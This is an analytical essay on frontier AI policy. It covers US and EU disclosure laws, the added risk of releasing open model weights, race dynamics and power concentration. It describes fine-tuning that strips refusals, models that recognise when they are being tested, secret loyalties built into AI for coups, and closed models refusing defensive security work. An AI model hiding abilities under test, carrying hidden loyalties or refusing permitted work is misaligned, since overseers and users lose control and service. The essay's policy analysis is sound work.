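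OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement reproduced in the Financial Express article *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, it said the breach went beyond what their letter described and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It declined to give details because it generally keeps employment matters private. It also said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors, whom its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised wider access in September.

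Nobody outside OpenAI can settle this dispute without seeing the company's evidence. The researchers' account fits their public record of criticism, but employees who do excellent safety work can also mishandle confidential documents. More generally, an employee who works with an outside investigator has to share sensitive information, and the company decides afterwards whether they shared too much. Clear written rules, agreed with the investigator beforehand, would protect both sides better than relying on trust.

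California's SB 53 gives some whistleblower protection to employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of the most serious incidents, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to raise concerns internally. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. The law protects reports to the authorities or to responsible people within the company, so an employee who tells METR, an outside evaluator, the same thing may have no protection.

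### What the law requires

SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both place their heaviest duties on companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce those rules since 2 August 2026.

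| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and its code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published by the company | Safety framework and reports on released models | Much the same | A summary of training content, among other things |
| Internal use | Confidential risk summaries every quarter | Confidential risk summaries every quarter | Probably covered, but detailed reports are due only for models on the market |
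| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days | Report within 72 hours | Report throughout the model's life |
| Who checks | The state can pass reports on but has no set way to verify them | A new state office, with help from a research centre | The Commission, which can evaluate models |

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain the reasoning behind California's law in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Nobody knows enough about AI's risks to write detailed rules that will last, so the state lets companies design their own precautions, makes them disclose the evidence and gives officials some power to check it. Singer and colleagues think California still needs better ways to evaluate models and to make sure it hears enough about serious incidents.

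Kwon and Casper are more critical of these checks. Regulators receive a summary of the risks from internal use, not the test results behind it. A company must review its risk assessments before using a model "extensively" internally, but the law doesn't define "extensively". The company also decides which changes to a model are big enough to disclose. Suppose it assesses a model in January and adds a new tool every day in February. By March the model may be able to do far more, yet the company could treat each change as too small to disclose.

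The laws also focus on catastrophes. According to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026), New York defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A false police tip falls far below that threshold. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI has asked the state to require companies to monitor models during training and testing for serious incidents, such as breaking through another organisation's security. This suggests that California's law doesn't clearly require monitoring that might have caught the Hugging Face break-in sooner.

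New York will require large developers to register, so officials will at least know whom to ask. A state-backed centre will evaluate models independently and help review the companies' safety frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Penalties are low, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. From the start of 2027, Illinois will go further in one respect by requiring independent audits of whether companies follow their own rules.

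The European Commission has the strongest powers of the three. It can demand documents, evaluate models directly or through independent experts, and restrict their sale. Its evaluations can go well beyond black-box testing because it can request access to source code. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $10 billion, that is up to $300 million, 100 times New York's maximum for a repeat violation.

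These powers are harder to use on a secret model, because the Commission can demand detailed information but officials first need to know there is something to ask about. Kwon and Casper think the AI Act covers most internal deployment in the EU, because it applies to systems a company puts into service for its own use. But the Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research, and nobody has tested where that exemption ends.

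Disclosure laws can't replace openness for researchers who want to study how a model works, since a confidential summary in a regulator's files is no use to them. Such a summary also doesn't let a journalist or a free-software maintainer challenge the company's claims, as anyone can with an open-weight model. But open weights were never much of a check on internal deployment, and a good law could do more. It would give investigators a legal right to the kind of access METR had at OpenAI by invitation, and would let them publish their findings without the company's approval.

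## How much danger does releasing model weights add?

A developer that releases a model's weights can't take them back, see who uses them or keep the safeguards in place. The added danger depends on the type of misuse. Open-weight image models have already made sexual abuse imagery easier to produce, and open-weight language models can now help with some serious hacking. Experiments with models from 2025 found little added danger of biological attacks, but the best open-weight models of late 2026 are much stronger.

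### What a developer gives up

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to an earlier version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025. People were downloading it more than 3 million times a month, and OpenAI had no way to recall the copies. A site such as Hugging Face can delete a dangerous model, which stops many casual users, but anyone who already has the file can post it elsewhere.

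People who run their own copy of a model can leave out the filters a closed service would apply, and fine-tuning can undo the model's training to refuse dangerous requests. Most people who want an unsafe version don't have to make one, because others have published thousands of open-weight models with the safeguards disabled. Tse and colleagues add that fine-tuning on harmless data can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards.

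The provider of a closed model can also notice that a customer keeps asking about explosives and suspend the account. The developer of an open-weight model doesn't see users' requests. If the developer discovers a flaw, it can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone switch.

The size of the largest open-weight models offers some protection against misuse. Few people own the 64 or more chips that Moonshot recommends for Kimi K3, so Tse and colleagues expect misuse of these models to come mainly from well-funded groups. Smaller attackers can rent the model from a hosting company, but that company could watch for abuse.

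### Where the developers and researchers stand

Some critics have accused Anthropic of wanting to ban open weights to protect its business. On 27 July 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company had "never advocated" for a ban, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). He called open-weight models without dangerous abilities a public good. The Free Press Journal's *'Anthropic Has Never Advocated For A Ban On Open-Weights Models'* reports that he thinks open weights carry a somewhat higher risk of misuse. But he mainly fears that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI, which it could do without releasing anything.

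Amodei also sees little point in banning American companies from using Chinese models, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses" (The Decoder, *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance*). He would rather governments require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

Five days earlier, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had reported that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. Both sell closed models and could gain from rules that hold back free competitors. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, said this could amount to regulatory capture, in which rules meant for safety end up protecting the largest companies. By 27 July OpenAI had signed an industry letter against restricting open weights, but Anthropic had not.

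Z.ai has the opposite commercial interest but accepts much of the same argument. In the framework it wrote with the safety organisation Concordia AI, an open-weight model counts as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one, because more people can modify it and nobody can supervise those people. Under the framework, a developer would suspend the release of a model that crossed certain "red lines", such as those for biological threats.

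The second International AI Safety Report, by Bengio and colleagues, recommends no particular policy. It accepts that openness may do more good than harm for models too weak to be dangerous, but it warns developers to test what a bad actor could turn a model into before releasing its weights. Anthropic, Z.ai and the report therefore all accept open weights in some cases and want models tested before release. They disagree more about how dangerous particular models are, and experiments can help settle that.

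### Danger compared with what?

An open-weight model that explains how a virus spreads adds little danger if Wikipedia has the same explanation. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues therefore argue in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that researchers should measure marginal risk, the danger a release adds beyond what people can already do with existing tools. They divide the work into six steps, applied below to two threats using evidence from 2025 and 2026.

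| Step | Attacking users who haven't installed a software fix | A novice making a known virus |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the threat: who would do what, and with which resources | A criminal studies a published fix and writes an attack | Someone with little training follows instructions in a laboratory |
| 2. Describe the risk without open models | Experts already do this by hand | Much of the information is online, but the practical skills are hard to learn |
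| 3. Describe the existing defences | Frequent updates, several layers of protection | Checks on orders for DNA, detection of outbreaks, stocks of medicines |
| 4. Look for evidence of added risk | GLM-5.3 wrote working attacks on six Firefox releases for about $1,000 each | Little sign of it with models from mid-2025 |
| 5. Ask how easily new defences could help | Developers can hold back fixes until they ship them | Better checks on DNA orders could help soon; new vaccines take much longer |
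| 6. State what is uncertain | Preparing the Firefox tests was expensive, and attacks on Chrome failed | Newer models or more skilled users might do better |

In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues assessed AI that finds software flaws step by step and judged the marginal risk of open models to be low. They knew of no attacker who had succeeded with an open model, and they assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. The Firefox attacks by Ament and colleagues have weakened that conclusion. An attacker who tried the same thing through a closed service might run into its filters or lose the account.

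By contrast, Kapoor and colleagues found the marginal risk considerable for fake sexual images of real people. Making such images with photo-editing software took skill, but a fine-tuned open-weight image model lets someone with no skill make them on a laptop. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight models have already become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

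The estimated danger depends heavily on what the model is compared with. Kimi K3 can help an attacker far more than a web search can, and somewhat more than an equally capable closed model that blocks dangerous requests. It adds almost no danger compared with another open-weight model of the same strength.

Measuring only the risk each release adds creates a problem when many developers release models one after another. Suppose, hypothetically, that each release raises an attacker's chance of success by 5% over the previous release. Every developer can truthfully call its own contribution small, but after 15 releases the chance has roughly doubled (1.05¹⁵ ≈ 2.08). Developers should therefore also measure absolute risk, or what an attacker could do with the model regardless of what is already available.

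Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their steps for assessing marginal risk offer no way to weigh the danger of a release against its benefits, or to account for threats that nobody has thought of.

### OpenAI's attempt to make its own model dangerous

Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI tried to estimate how dangerous an attacker could make it. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe the test in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. Using OpenAI's own training methods, they played an attacker with expert staff and a computing budget of at least $1 million, but without the means to train such a model from scratch.

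They first trained the model to stop refusing dangerous requests. Its refusals fell to nearly zero, and its other abilities stayed about the same. They then trained one version on biology, with a web browser, and another on 264 hacking challenges. They compared the results with those of OpenAI's closed model o3 and open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

The biology version scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lower on the other three. It was much worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. On further tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit, it did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek's R1 with a browser. The hacking version was barely better than the original and still worse than o3. Neither could break into any of the simulated computer networks without hints.

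Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a little, but not much, to what people could do in biology with open-weight models. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), a company safety group reviewed the work and found that even the modified model stayed below the level OpenAI calls "High", at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

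OpenAI wanted to release gpt-oss, so it had an interest in this result. But the researchers probably overestimated how much danger gpt-oss added, because they didn't give the other open-weight models the same dangerous training. A more serious weakness is that they had only small sets of training examples and mostly used harmless questions as stand-ins for dangerous ones. Using o3 as the yardstick also matters, because OpenAI had already released a stronger product, ChatGPT Agent, which it treated as "High" in biology as a precaution.

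Wallace and colleagues warned that their reassuring result might not hold for long, because even small open models might reach the "High" level if progress continued.

### Novices in a laboratory

A model can answer biology questions well and still be of little use in laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in a randomised trial with 153 people in Massachusetts. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked without guidance on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless substitute.

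The researchers gave 76 people internet access without AI, and gave the other 77 both the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models were closed but ran without the classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests, so using them was close to using equally capable open-weight models with their outside filters removed.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did better at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded against 55.3%, though chance could explain that gap. The AI group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

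The models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials, and novices would have had trouble noticing. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Watching someone handle cells may teach a beginner more than reading about it.

The trial was too small to rule out a moderate effect on the central tasks. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but only nine people across both groups finished. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, a trial like this would have detected the effect only about 36% of the time.

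A real attacker would face extra difficulties, because the researchers supplied a working laboratory and the materials, and the participants never had to combine the tasks into one project. But a later model that gave correct DNA sequences would remove one of the AI group's main obstacles.

### Leaving the dangerous knowledge out

Because a released model's safeguards are so easy to remove, a developer might try to keep the model from learning the dangerous material at all. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on about 550 billion tokens. For some of the models, they first removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list associated with biological threats, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main training set. For the last stage of training, another version of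 the filter used a small classifier to keep harmless documents that the list would have removed. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing power as training.

The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on general knowledge but much worse on questions about dangerous biology. On one type of question, they did no better than chance.

The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the filtered models on up to 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. After 10,000 steps, the filtered models still had much less of it than the unfiltered one. Safeguards that developers add to a finished model usually fail within a few hundred steps. One of those safeguards stopped working even after further training on ordinary Wikipedia text, which had no such effect on the filtered models.

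However, a model can still use a fact it doesn't know if the fact is supplied to it. When O'Brien and colleagues included the relevant passage in the question, the filtered models answered well. Another type of safeguard helped prevent this, but no combination of safeguards withstood an attack that used both further training and supplied text. A model with a search tool could find some of the missing passages itself, although a person could also search for them without the model.

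Running the attack for ten thousand steps isn't a great obstacle either, since it took about 17 hours on two chips. O'Brien and colleagues think good training material would be harder to get than computing power. The biology documents and test questions they used are a fairly harmless substitute for dangerous material, and they belong to a set that cost more than $200,000 to make.

OpenAI had less success with a milder form of filtering. It roughly halved the text from several biology datasets when it trained gpt-oss, but the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed model trained without that cut. A model can probably learn most facts from the half that remains. Nobody has shown that the stricter filter works on a model the size of Kimi K3, which has about 400 times as many weights as the models in *Deep Ignorance*.

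Filtering is also likely to suit some dangers better than others. Few people need an assistant that knows how to make a virus more infectious, but programmers need one that understands software flaws. Casper and colleagues call it an open question whether filtering can remove the ability to attack software without removing the ability to defend it.

### What the experiments leave open

Wallace and colleagues tested how AI experts could modify a model, and Hong and colleagues tested what novices could do with one. Neither study gave a modified model to a trained biologist, who could ask better questions and spot wrong answers. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, finds that developers often leave assumptions about the attacker unstated, and proposes that they specify the attacker's skills, money, equipment and time before testing. A result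 of "no significant help" could then apply to a particular kind of attacker instead of everyone.

The models in these experiments are also out of date. In February 2026, as Zhang recounts, Anthropic said it couldn't confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately well-funded state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. Five months later, Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3, which nearly matched the newer Claude Fable 5 on one test. We can infer little about biology from that test, but it would be unwise to assume from experiments with gpt-oss that today's open-weight models are too weak to help.

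Newer tests wouldn't settle the matter either, because testers can't prove that a dangerous ability is absent. Bengio and colleagues add that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so tests could miss some of their abilities. A developer that can't withdraw its model after release has more reason to be sure beforehand that it lacks dangerous abilities.

### Closed models get misused too

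Keeping a model closed doesn't prevent misuse. Bengio and colleagues report that criminals and groups with links to governments already use AI tools in cyberattacks, and that attackers still often get around the safeguards of closed models. Kapoor and colleagues note that customers have removed safeguards from closed models through the fine-tuning services that some developers sell. But when the provider of a closed model fixes a weakness, the fix reaches every user at once. People who misuse a closed model also leave records with the company, which may deter some of them.

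Someone could also steal a closed model. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed case as of December 2025, but they doubted that AI data centres could keep out the most capable attackers. Some of the necessary protections, such as securing the supply of hardware, would take years. A stolen frontier model could be worse than an open release, because the thief would have a stronger model than anyone can download and outsiders couldn't study it. The risk of theft is a good reason to protect weights better but a weaker reason to publish them, since publication would give the model to everyone the protection was meant to keep out.

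Relying on a few closed providers also has dangers, as Hugging Face found when closed models refused to help it investigate a break-in it had suffered. Security researchers have also complained that the safeguards on Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 block defensive work, according to The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic backs open-weight AI models*. An open-weight model is a useful fallback, but if thousands of applications use the same one, they all share its flaws, and their owners may never install a corrected version. Several good models from different developers would help with both problems.

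### Do defenders gain more than attackers?

Supporters of open weights argue that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. In the statement Anthropic published in July, Amodei thought it at least as likely that broad access helps attackers more. He gave the example of biology, where a sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a defence would take years even if it went well.

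His argument is stronger for biology than for software. A programmer can repair a flaw in an afternoon and send the repair to millions of computers, but nobody can make millions of people immune that quickly. Almost anyone who maintains a program may also need AI to check it, so a scheme that approves users one by one will miss most of them. Far fewer organisations develop vaccines, and a company could give them access to a closed model without publishing the weights. Restricting models with dangerous biological abilities would therefore hinder defenders less than restricting models that are good at hacking.

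The evidence on whether attackers or defenders benefit more is still weak, even in software. Zhang cites an early survey in which experts leaned towards attackers having the advantage, at least in the short term. Bengio and colleagues cite one study that found the same in biology, but describe the overall balance as uncertain.

### One country's rules

A restriction in one country doesn't bind developers elsewhere. If the United States had stopped its companies from releasing weights in November 2026, attackers could still have downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was stronger than any American open-weight model. Amodei accepts that even the safety tests he wants would need support from other countries, including China, to be fully effective.

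A developer can justify almost any release by arguing that somebody else will probably publish a similar model soon. This argument works for a model that trails the best one already available, but not for the first open-weight model to reach a dangerous ability. The decision to release that first model matters much more than the decisions of developers who follow. Z.ai's framework suggests that some Chinese developers might hold back such a model, although nothing in it forces them to.

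### What a few months can buy

Open-weight models have recently taken about half a year to match the best closed ones at hacking. Through Glasswing, Anthropic tried to use that time to give defenders a head start.

Whether half a year is enough depends on the defence. Suppose a closed model gains a dangerous ability in January and an open-weight model has it by July. If software companies need three months to write and deliver fixes for the flaws it can find, they finish three months before the open release. A new vaccine that takes two years would leave people exposed for 18 months after the release. Slowing open developers by another three months would reduce that to 15 months. Most of the protection would have to come from measures that are quicker to introduce, such as checks on DNA orders.

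Delay also doesn't stop an ability from spreading. Once one developer has released weights with that ability, attackers can keep using them, so it changes little if another developer later holds back. A delay is worth much less if nobody outside the company knows about the ability. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, software makers learned that they had to hurry. If a company found a similar ability in a secret model and told nobody, software makers would have no reason to hurry.

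## Does openness speed up a race or prevent a concentration of power?

Openness can do both. Publishing methods helps rivals catch up, which leaves the leader less time to make its AI safe. But if developers keep everything secret, one company or government could gain power that nobody else can check. Open weights offer limited protection against that, because they come out months after the leading closed models and need a lot of chips to run. Telling outsiders what unreleased models can do would help with both problems, though it could also push a close rival to move faster.

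### Bostrom's analysis

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom considered the effects of openness in the short term and around the arrival of superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. In the short term he expected almost any kind of openness to do more good than harm, since more people can use a technique once it is free. For the long term he considered the control problem, which is how to make an AI do what its designers intend, and the political problem, which is how to get the people who control such an AI to use it for the common good.

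| What a developer shares | Bostrom's long-term view | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Science and code | Risky late in a race, less so early on | Rivals draw level |
| Data | Much the same, with added privacy problems | As above, though many datasets suit only one use |
| Safety methods | Good, if they reveal little else | Every developer can use them, and outsiders can improve them |
| Capabilities and forecasts | Mixed | Society can prepare, but rivals may race harder |
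| Goals and governance | Generally good | Rivals have less to fear from losing |

If every developer has the same algorithms, only computing power and data separate them, so more of them will be close to the front. Suppose part of a safety mechanism can be built only after the rest of the AI works, and building it takes six months. A developer with a year's lead can do this work and stay ahead, but one with a month's lead will be overtaken by a team that skips it. A developer with a short lead will also lose it if the safe version of its AI runs much more slowly than the unsafe one.

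A race with more teams is also more likely to include a reckless one. If each team has a 10% chance of going ahead without safeguards (an invented figure), the chance that at least one does is 27% with three teams and 88% with 20. The blogger Scott Alexander made a similar argument in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), writing that open release lets the most careless person in the world set the pace.

Sharing safety methods is different because it helps a careful team without giving its rivals much else. Outsiders may be especially useful here because, as Bostrom points out, developers get plenty of feedback on how capable their AI is but much less on how safe it is, so they can more easily fool themselves about safety. Openness about goals also helps, because a developer that expects to share in the benefits even if it loses has less reason to rush.

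Bostrom also thought a project might publish early and close later, since its early methods would have spread by the final stage anyway. But a developer that can close whenever it likes hasn't made a credible promise to share. OpenAI has followed roughly this course, whatever its reasons, despite its founding statement about publishing.

His overall verdict depends partly on whose interests count. Almost 1% of the world's population dies each year, so people alive today could gain a lot from getting powerful AI sooner. If future generations count equally, avoiding a catastrophe matters much more than speed.

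### A race in numbers

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability, c, between 0 and µ, then chooses its level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins.

The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e measures the enmity between teams. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The parameter µ measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

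Take two teams with e = 1 and µ = 2, and suppose their capabilities turn out to be 1.5 and 1.2. What happens depends on what they know:

- **Neither team knows any capability, even its own.** If a team cuts its safety by a small amount d, its chance of winning rises by d/2. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases the cut adds d to the risk, which costs it d/2 on average. It gains nothing, so both teams choose complete safety. The stronger team wins by 0.5 to 0.2, and there is no disaster.
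- **Each team knows only its own capability.** In equilibrium each sets its safety at half its capability, so they choose 0.75 and 0.6. The stronger team wins by 0.75 to 0.6, with a 25% risk of disaster.
- **Both teams know both capabilities.** The weaker team could drop every precaution and score 1.2. The stronger team can therefore afford a safety level of only 0.3, which leaves a 70% risk.

Averaged over every possible pair of capabilities, the risk of disaster is 0%, 33% and 42% respectively. The same formulas give these results for other cases:

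| Teams | Enmity (e) | Range of capability (µ) | Nobody knows | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In the two-team cases, most of the added danger comes from teams learning their own capability. In 2013 Armstrong and his co-authors could reasonably say that teams didn't know this, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Today's companies test their models constantly, so the relevant comparison is between the last two columns. Learning about rivals raises the risk from 33% to 42% in the first case but lowers it from 56% to 42% in the third, so the result is a weaker argument against transparency than it first appears.

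The model also helps to explain Bostrom's concern about sharing methods. When both teams know everything, the winner's safety is the gap between them divided by their enmity, e, up to a maximum of 1. If publication halves the gap in the example from 0.3 to 0.15, the risk rises from 70% to 85%. But Armstrong and colleagues list shared discoveries among the ways to build trust. If sharing also halved the enmity, safety would return to 0.3 and the risk to 70%.

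### Where the industry differs from the model

*Racing to the Precipice* assumes a single race with one winner, in which safety precautions always slow developers down. But today several companies sell models of similar strength and replace them every few months, and some precautions help them win business customers. The paper also assumes that an accident hurts everyone equally, while *To regulate or not* (2019) assumes that the risk falls only on the developer who ignores safety. Real accidents lie somewhere between the two, since a company whose model breaks into another firm's systems harms both the victim and itself.

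In the model, how much the leader hurries depends on the gap between it and the runner-up. At the frontier the runner-up is usually another closed company, so an open developer several months behind does little to hurry the leader. The open developer would matter more if the leading companies agreed to pause. If it was four months behind and kept progressing at the same rate, it would catch up about four months into the pause, and the companies would then have to end the pause or give up their lead.

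The teams in the 2013 model can't make or enforce such an agreement, because each chooses its level of safety only once. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change speed at any time and respond to each other. A safety threshold, such as the state of alignment research, advances steadily. When the stronger firm's AI gets ahead of that threshold, a disaster that ends both firms' profits becomes possible. If the danger is low, the firms race. If it is high enough, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and self-interest can hold both firms back. At intermediate levels of danger, either outcome is possible.

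Hidden progress makes restraint harder in this model, because the longer a firm can hide its progress, the more it gains by breaking an agreement. Suppose two firms agree to advance at 40% of full speed and one secretly advances at 100%. That firm gains the equivalent of 0.6 months of full-speed work if its rival finds out after one month, and six months if the rival finds out after ten. So knowledge of a rival's capabilities can increase the danger when teams choose only once, but reduce it when they can watch and respond. The second situation is closer to today's industry, although companies can see each other's released products much better than their internal models.

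In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) challenges the idea that sharing methods speeds up a race. Gan models three labs during the period in which AI goes from automating programming to surpassing human scientists in every field. Racing labs get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they followed a common rule on how much computing power goes to research, they would take 69 months and the chance would fall to 4.1%. The 18 months and the 75% come from another group's worked example, so the results are illustrations rather than forecasts.

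If every lab published its findings at once, the labs in Gan's model would slow to the same pace as under the common rule, because no lab could gain a lead. Each lab's research would also make every lab's AI more dangerous, so each would have to take the full danger into account.

Bostrom and Gan disagree less than they seem to. Bostrom worries about rivals who are close together but can still win, whereas Gan assumes that nobody can win. Real publication is closer to Bostrom's case because it comes late and leaves things out, as Gan acknowledges. Gan also assumes that the labs are much alike, so none is reckless. Partial openness about methods could therefore be worse for safety than either full openness or secrecy.

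Countries might also share knowledge in exchange for restraint. *The IAEA Solution* analyses a pact in which a country that is behind gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Unlike publishing everything to everyone, this arrangement lets the leader stop sharing if the other side breaks the pact.

These arguments are theoretical, and there is little evidence from behaviour. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that participants in a simplified race chose the unsafe option more often when they were behind. They also responded to their opponent's last move. By contrast, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a theoretical study of rival states, finds that a weak laggard holds back from a risky technology until it catches up. If the experiment is the better guide, a leader can't make a race safe only by pulling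 further ahead. But participants in an experiment have much less at stake than a company or a government.

### Power that nobody can check

The opposing argument concerns what happens if secrecy works. In 2025 Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organisation, published a report on how a small group could use AI to seize power in a country. A coup today requires the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who can refuse. AI that could do their jobs would remove that check.

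The Forethought report describes three routes to a concentration of power. A head of state or company could command AI workers loyal to them personally. Someone could build a secret loyalty into AI systems that an army later adopts. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at hacking, planning or designing weapons. Secrecy makes each route easier because fewer people can notice what is happening.

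Power could also concentrate without a coup. Andy Konwinski, who co-founded the software company Databricks, expects two or three companies to own AI and everyone else to rent it on those companies' terms. He calls this "feudalism with better branding" (Heath, 2026, *The fight to keep AI research in the open*). His institute convened Open Frontier, the June 2026 meeting in San Francisco where researchers shared that worry.

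Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, takes the dangers of misuse seriously but opposes letting a few companies decide who may work at the frontier. His example is the hidden restrictions on Claude Fable 5, aimed at people who seemed to be training competing models. Anthropic soon dropped them, but Konwinski objects that the company assumed the decision was its to make. He compares AI with the internet, which grew on open protocols that anyone could use without permission. The comparison is imperfect because anyone with a modest computer could build on those protocols, while training a new frontier model costs billions of dollars.

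*Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power* (Asawa and Gonzalez, 2026) compares AI with nuclear weapons. Governments kept their designs secret, but enough independent scientists understood the physics to warn the public and challenge official policy. Fewer and fewer people outside AI companies understand how the most capable models work, so there may be nobody as well placed to challenge the companies.

Spreading power more widely also has dangers. Bostrom considered a hypothetical future weapon that would be cheap to make and very expensive to defend against. The more independent groups could make it, the more likely one of them would be to use it. He therefore saw some value in a world that could coordinate its decisions, even though a small group might abuse that arrangement.

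Openness could even help a small group to win. Suppose powerful AI needs three key ideas, and a large company has a 90% chance of finding each while a lone researcher has a 10% chance. If both work in secret, the company has a 73% chance of finding all three and the researcher has a 0.1% chance. If others publish two of the ideas, the company's chance rises to 90% and the researcher's to 10%. This example, adapted from Bostrom, matters only if ideas are the bottleneck. At the moment, a lone researcher with all three ideas would still need a huge number of chips.

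### Would open weights prevent it?

Open weights limit the ordinary commercial power of AI companies. Customers who dislike a company's prices or rules can switch to an open model a few months older. Journalists and opposition parties can also keep using AI if a company or government cuts them off. This protection works reasonably well while progress is steady and being a few months behind makes only a modest difference.

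Openness would be a much weaker check on concentrated power if AI rapidly sped up its own development. In Gan's 18-month scenario, the leader needs about 15 months to get halfway and three to finish. An open developer four months behind would still be less than halfway when the leader finished. The real gap would probably be longer, since estimates of about four months count from public releases.

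Smith and colleagues warn that openness doesn't redistribute much control if few people have the necessary computing power. At 64 chips for each copy of Kimi K3, a company with 640,000 chips could run 10,000 copies, which would give it far more AI labour than a university that could run only one, even though both used identical weights. Smith and colleagues add that a dominant company can strengthen its position by opening only some of its tools, because outside developers then build on its standards.

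Open weights would also do little about secret loyalties. Outsiders could search a model for them, but current methods can't rule them out, and an army might use a different version from the public one.

Stronger open models would solve one part of this problem and worsen another. *Mythos and AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2026 forum post, argues that once open models can hack as well as Claude Mythos Preview, a smaller group will be able to disrupt a country at a critical moment. Asawa and Gonzalez describe the same dilemma. Weaker open models avoid the safety problem but leave power where it is, while equally strong ones would have safeguards that nobody can enforce. Open weights therefore help against companies that overcharge or exclude people, but they are a poor defence against a sudden seizure of power.

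### Showing abilities without sharing weights

A developer could instead reveal what its best models can do, including those it uses only internally, but keep the weights and methods secret. Governments and the public would have time to react before one organisation got too far ahead. Rivals that had agreed to slow down could check on one another. A reckless developer would learn that something was possible, but would still have to work out how.

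Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview was a partial test of whether openness speeds up a race. It gave software makers a few months' warning before Z.ai released an open-weight model that was also strong at hacking. Nobody outside Z.ai can tell whether the announcement made the company work faster.

Disclosure could still intensify a close race. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* finds that when capabilities are revealed, states compete less if they discover they are far apart but may compete harder if they discover they are close. Describing an ability can also point rivals towards the method, as happened when OpenAI released o1. Developers could reduce this effect by reporting what a model can do but not which change in training made it possible.

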